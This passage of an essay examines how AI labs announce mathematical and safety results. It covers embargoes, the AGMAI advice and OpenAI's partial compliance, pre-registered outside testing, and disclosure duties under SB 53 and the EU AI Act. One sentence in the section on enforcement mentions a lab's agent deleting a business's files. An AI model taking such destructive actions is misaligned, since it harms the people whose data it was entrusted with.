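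Embargoes delay news coverage of a paper, which gives reporters time to ask other experts about it. A journal can stop giving early access to a reporter who breaks an embargo. Since 1969, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has also generally refused papers whose authors had already given the main results to the press, except when public health is at stake. But not every journal did this, and *Nature* published Weissmann's interferon paper after Biogen's press conference.

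An embargo restrains only the labs that agree to it. At the 2025 Olympiad, Harmonic waited for its agreed date, while OpenAI, which had no such agreement, announced nine days before Harmonic. According to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, one coordinator said OpenAI hadn't even waited for the closing ceremony to end. That contradicts Brown's account. Two larger rivals had already received press coverage by the time Harmonic could announce.

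Two teams can also agree to publish on the same day, so that neither gains by finishing slightly sooner. This worked for the human genome but failed for cold fusion, because Brigham Young University had no way to hold the University of Utah to the agreement. A dated record can make such agreements less risky. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have published a cryptographic hash of their Euler proof in August without revealing even the subject, as Anthropic did with software flaws. The hash would have shown that they had the proof by then, though it would not have stopped OpenAI from looking for its own.

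### The advice of September 29, 2026

On September 21, OpenAI announced that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, and that it was working out how to tell mathematicians about them (OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the Fields medalists' letter, and Martin Hairer, who supports it.

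AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice eight days later. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that labs stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest of the advice is for labs that continue this testing.

If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual routine of a preprint, peer review and talks. If nobody understands the proof yet, the lab should also search the literature and cite whoever first had each idea, even if its model came up with the idea independently. This avoids having to trace where the model got an idea, since a model keeps no record of that. The lab should also explain how it came to try each problem, which would have required OpenAI to mention the rumor about Navier–Stokes.

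AGMAI also wants labs to release significant results as soon as possible. OpenAI had announced more than 100 solutions without giving details, so a mathematician working on an open problem could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved it. Careful citation can slow a release, so AGMAI says labs should have their models do the searching and rewriting.

### How much of the advice did OpenAI follow?

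OpenAI published its October results a week after receiving this advice, and said it had drawn on the advice. The table compares the advice with how OpenAI published those results, using OpenAI's account and the count by Leech and colleagues.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Used an unreleased model |
| Find and cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
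| Write readable papers | Promised better explanations in future releases |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with rules for revising and citing papers |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts for each result | Published them for 10 of 372 results |
| Summarize the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries |
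| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average, in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Gave complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of results |
| Report failed attempts | Said it had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Pay for human understanding through an existing nonprofit | Pledged $5 million through the Simons Foundation nine days later |

The number of failed attempts is the most useful thing OpenAI disclosed. With it, readers can calculate that the model got a result on about 9 percent of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues put the rate for an earlier announcement at 45 percent. The problems may have been harder this time, but readers couldn't have compared the rates without knowing how many attempts failed.

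The clearest failure is that OpenAI withheld the prompts for 97 percent of the results. Publishing them should have been easy, since most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI had also been more open about individual results in August, when it released a Lean proof and the model's narration of its thinking for all ten results, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In October it again explained the model's reasoning for ten results, but not for the other 362.

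The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), accused OpenAI of using AGMAI to look legitimate while ignoring its central request. AHM is right that OpenAI did not follow the request. OpenAI says it has to test internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and that it is working on releasing this model. András Juhász of Oxford gives a different reason to reject the request. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. Mathematicians who agree with him can still want the prompts and the citations.

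OpenAI did better on funding. On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), which pays for research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation manages the grants so that the labs don't choose who studies their results, which is what AGMAI had asked for. OpenAI is giving $5 million plus access to models and computing power, while Anthropic's $5 million includes the value of similar access, according to 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷* (2026). OpenAI's money comes to about $13,000 for each of the 372 results, or a few months' salary for a junior researcher. Many of the results won't need that much work, but the famous ones will need far more.

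Mathematicians are also building their own repositories. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) describes a site where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute AI-produced proofs. If such a site became the usual place to look for these proofs, labs would have a reason to submit their work there. OpenAI says it is exploring repositories run by the mathematical community.

### Can mathematicians change what they reward?

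Some mathematicians had anticipated the problem. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, by Jarod Alper, Michael Barany and 14 colleagues, came out on June 2, 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes dispute. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

It objects to companies announcing results through press releases and blog posts, seeking publicity "on market timelines" before specialists can evaluate the work. It calls on mathematicians to insist on peer-reviewed publication, say which AI tools they used, and say so when they can't trace where an idea came from. It also calls on publishers to let authors refuse to have their work used as training data, and on professional bodies to provide lawyers for mathematicians who work with companies. A lawyer might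 have helped Buckmaster, who spent two days negotiating with OpenAI on his own.

Journals and universities could enforce most of these recommendations on their own members. Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the declaration's writers, thought that disclosing tools might be the easiest to adopt, according to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*. Enforcing the recommendations on companies would be harder, because the writers admit that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. The writers also say that credit should go to people and never to automated systems, but six months later Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude.

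In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Their report, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), recommends moving away from placing the most value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce the proof with little work. Departments would give more credit for asking good questions and for turning AI proofs into something people can read. They would also recognize people who had independently proved a theorem, or made partial progress, before an AI's work overlapped with theirs. This resembles PLOS's promise to biologists who are beaten to a result, but the benefit comes when someone applies for a job.

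Giving less of the credit for a proof alone addresses the cause of the rush, because it changes the priority rule itself. In the earlier example of a checked proof, a mathematician with a rival explained more when the proof alone earned less of the credit, but stopped at 63 percent of a full explanation even when the proof alone earned nothing. So even a hiring committee that rewards explanation generously won't get every proof fully explained while rivals remain. Departments also have to trust one another to reward explanation, because a young mathematician who spends a year on it will suffer if the next department they apply to still counts theorems.

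These measures would not change what a lab gains from a famous result. They might even draw mathematicians to better rewards elsewhere, leaving the race for first proofs increasingly to companies.

### Testing before the announcement

Claims about what a model can do, or how safe it is, often come with nothing like a proof to check, so they need a different remedy. Before announcing such a claim, labs could let outsiders test the model, and settle the test plan before seeing any results.

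First Proof, a test that mathematicians built from unpublished research problems, shows why the plan matters. OpenAI tried the first set of problems in early 2026. It says in *first proof submissions* that its staff sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, and for some problems presented the best of a few attempts. It called the work "a fast sprint" and admitted that it fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

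A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five has a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). If an expert then picks out the correct answer, the model looks more than three times as reliable as it is. OpenAI deserves credit for describing its method, but most people who hear the score never read that description.

A plan fixed in advance would state which problems the model will face, how many attempts it gets, what help people may give and what counts as success. An independent tester would hold the problems, run the test and publish the score even if it was poor. This resembles a registered report. But perhaps few labs would volunteer. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026), the entrants in First Proof's second round were one OpenAI model and three systems from university groups.

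For safety, the plan also has to specify what the lab will do if the model fails. Safety frameworks are supposed to do this, but a lab can rewrite its own, as Anthropic did shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. Outside testers can't prevent such changes, and they depend on the lab for access and time. Some got only days with o3, which limited what they could report. Outside testing is strongest when testers can publish without the lab's permission and someone else requires the lab to wait for them to finish.

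### What does the law require?

Two sets of rules now oblige labs to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Midas Project thought OpenAI might have broken it when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to meet those duties. Providers can choose not to sign the code, but they must still comply with the Act.

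| | California's SB 53 | The EU's AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, by companies with revenue above $500 million a year | Those that pose a "systemic risk," which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new model by the day of release | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to reduce risks |
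| What regulators see | Regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company | The framework and model report in much fuller form |
| Outside testing | The lab must say how far it used outside testers | The lab must use outside testers, with some exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
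| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also forbids labs to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that a lab made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Before SB 53, a lab that broke the promises in its framework risked little more than embarrassment, but California's attorney general can now sue if a lab misleads people about following it.

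These duties would have made some of the hasty releases of 2025 harder. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model. Under SB 53, it would have had to publish the report by the day of release, unless it could show that it had offered the "experimental" version mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts. But SB 53 doesn't say how long testing must last, so a lab can comply by truthfully reporting that it tested a model for five days.

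The fines also differ greatly. A $1 million fine would equal about 40 minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for a company with that revenue would be about $390 million. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

Neither set of rules does much about a publicity race. A lab has to publish its safety report when it releases a model, but it can announce a theorem from an internal model without releasing anything. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk, so it would not have applied to Weil's post about the Erdős problems. The nearest US law for such claims is the ban on deceptive advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when, according to the commission,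 testing showed 53 percent accuracy on general writing. That ban is harder to apply to claims about a model that nobody can buy.

### Who can make a lab comply?

OpenAI doesn't need a grant, a university post or a paper in a good journal, so mathematicians can't punish it as they could punish a colleague. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026), Hairer acknowledges that labs can ignore the group and will probably try to turn its advice into good publicity. He joined anyway, because mathematicians who refused to say how labs should behave would be in a weak position to complain about them.

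Public criticism has had some effect. Ten days after the Fields medalists' letter, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then, OpenAI announced that it was seeking advice. It reported its failed attempts in October and soon after pledged money, which Euronews linked to the backlash in its headline, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026). But OpenAI mostly did what was easy. It kept using its internal model on open problems and revealed little about how it got the results. On October 6 it promised better citations, but 20 days later it released the Yang–Mills proof without properly crediting earlier work.

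Labs want mathematicians to assess their results, which gives mathematicians some leverage. The public believed the Yang–Mills result partly because David Gross's committee had assessed it. Experts could refuse to assess a result until the lab has published its prompts and traced its sources. AHM goes further and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. A refusal would work only if most experts joined in, and some will always want to see the proof. Refusing will also put less pressure on labs as computers do more of the checking.

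Employees may have more influence. Many mathematicians at the labs came from universities and probably still care what their old colleagues think. They also know which claims went out too early. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes managing serious risks when they report such dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't protect staff who complain that a press release gives a mathematician too little credit.

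A large business may leave a lab whose agent deletes its files, and shareholders can sue over a false claim that affected the share price. Apple's settlement over Siri shows that customers can also make a company pay for an exaggerated announcement. But hardly any customer will leave over a missing citation. Commercial pressure therefore adds to the law on safety, where the law is already strongest, and does little for researchers when a lab announces a result before they do.

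### When waiting costs lives

All these rules slow somebody down, and sometimes people need the result at once. In June 2020, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced in a press release that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. They posted a paper six days later, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it a month after the announcement. The researchers estimated that treating eight such patients would prevent one death. At that rate, waiting for journal publication would have led to about 1,000 more deaths for every 8,000 patients on ventilators during that month.

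The researchers had evidence from a large randomized trial, and their result held up. An urgent claim with weak evidence can do harm just as quickly, so urgency justifies shortening checks but not skipping them. Mathematical results are rarely urgent enough to justify even shorter checks, and nobody was in danger while OpenAI looked up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

Announcing an AI safety finding too early or too late can be dangerous. If a lab finds that its model can break into common software, defenders need to know soon, but a detailed announcement would help attackers. Security researchers usually handle this by telling the software's maker privately and publishing later, often after 90 days, whether or not the maker has fixed the flaw. The deadline stops the maker from stalling. Anthropic did something similar with the flaws that its Mythos Preview model found.

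A lab can also separate the warning from the claim to be first. It can send regulators and affected companies a rough account immediately, and wait to make any public claim about its model until outsiders have tested it. SB 53 already requires early reports to the authorities in the worst cases. A lab that learns of an imminent risk of death must report it within 24 hours, even if it hasn't finished investigating.
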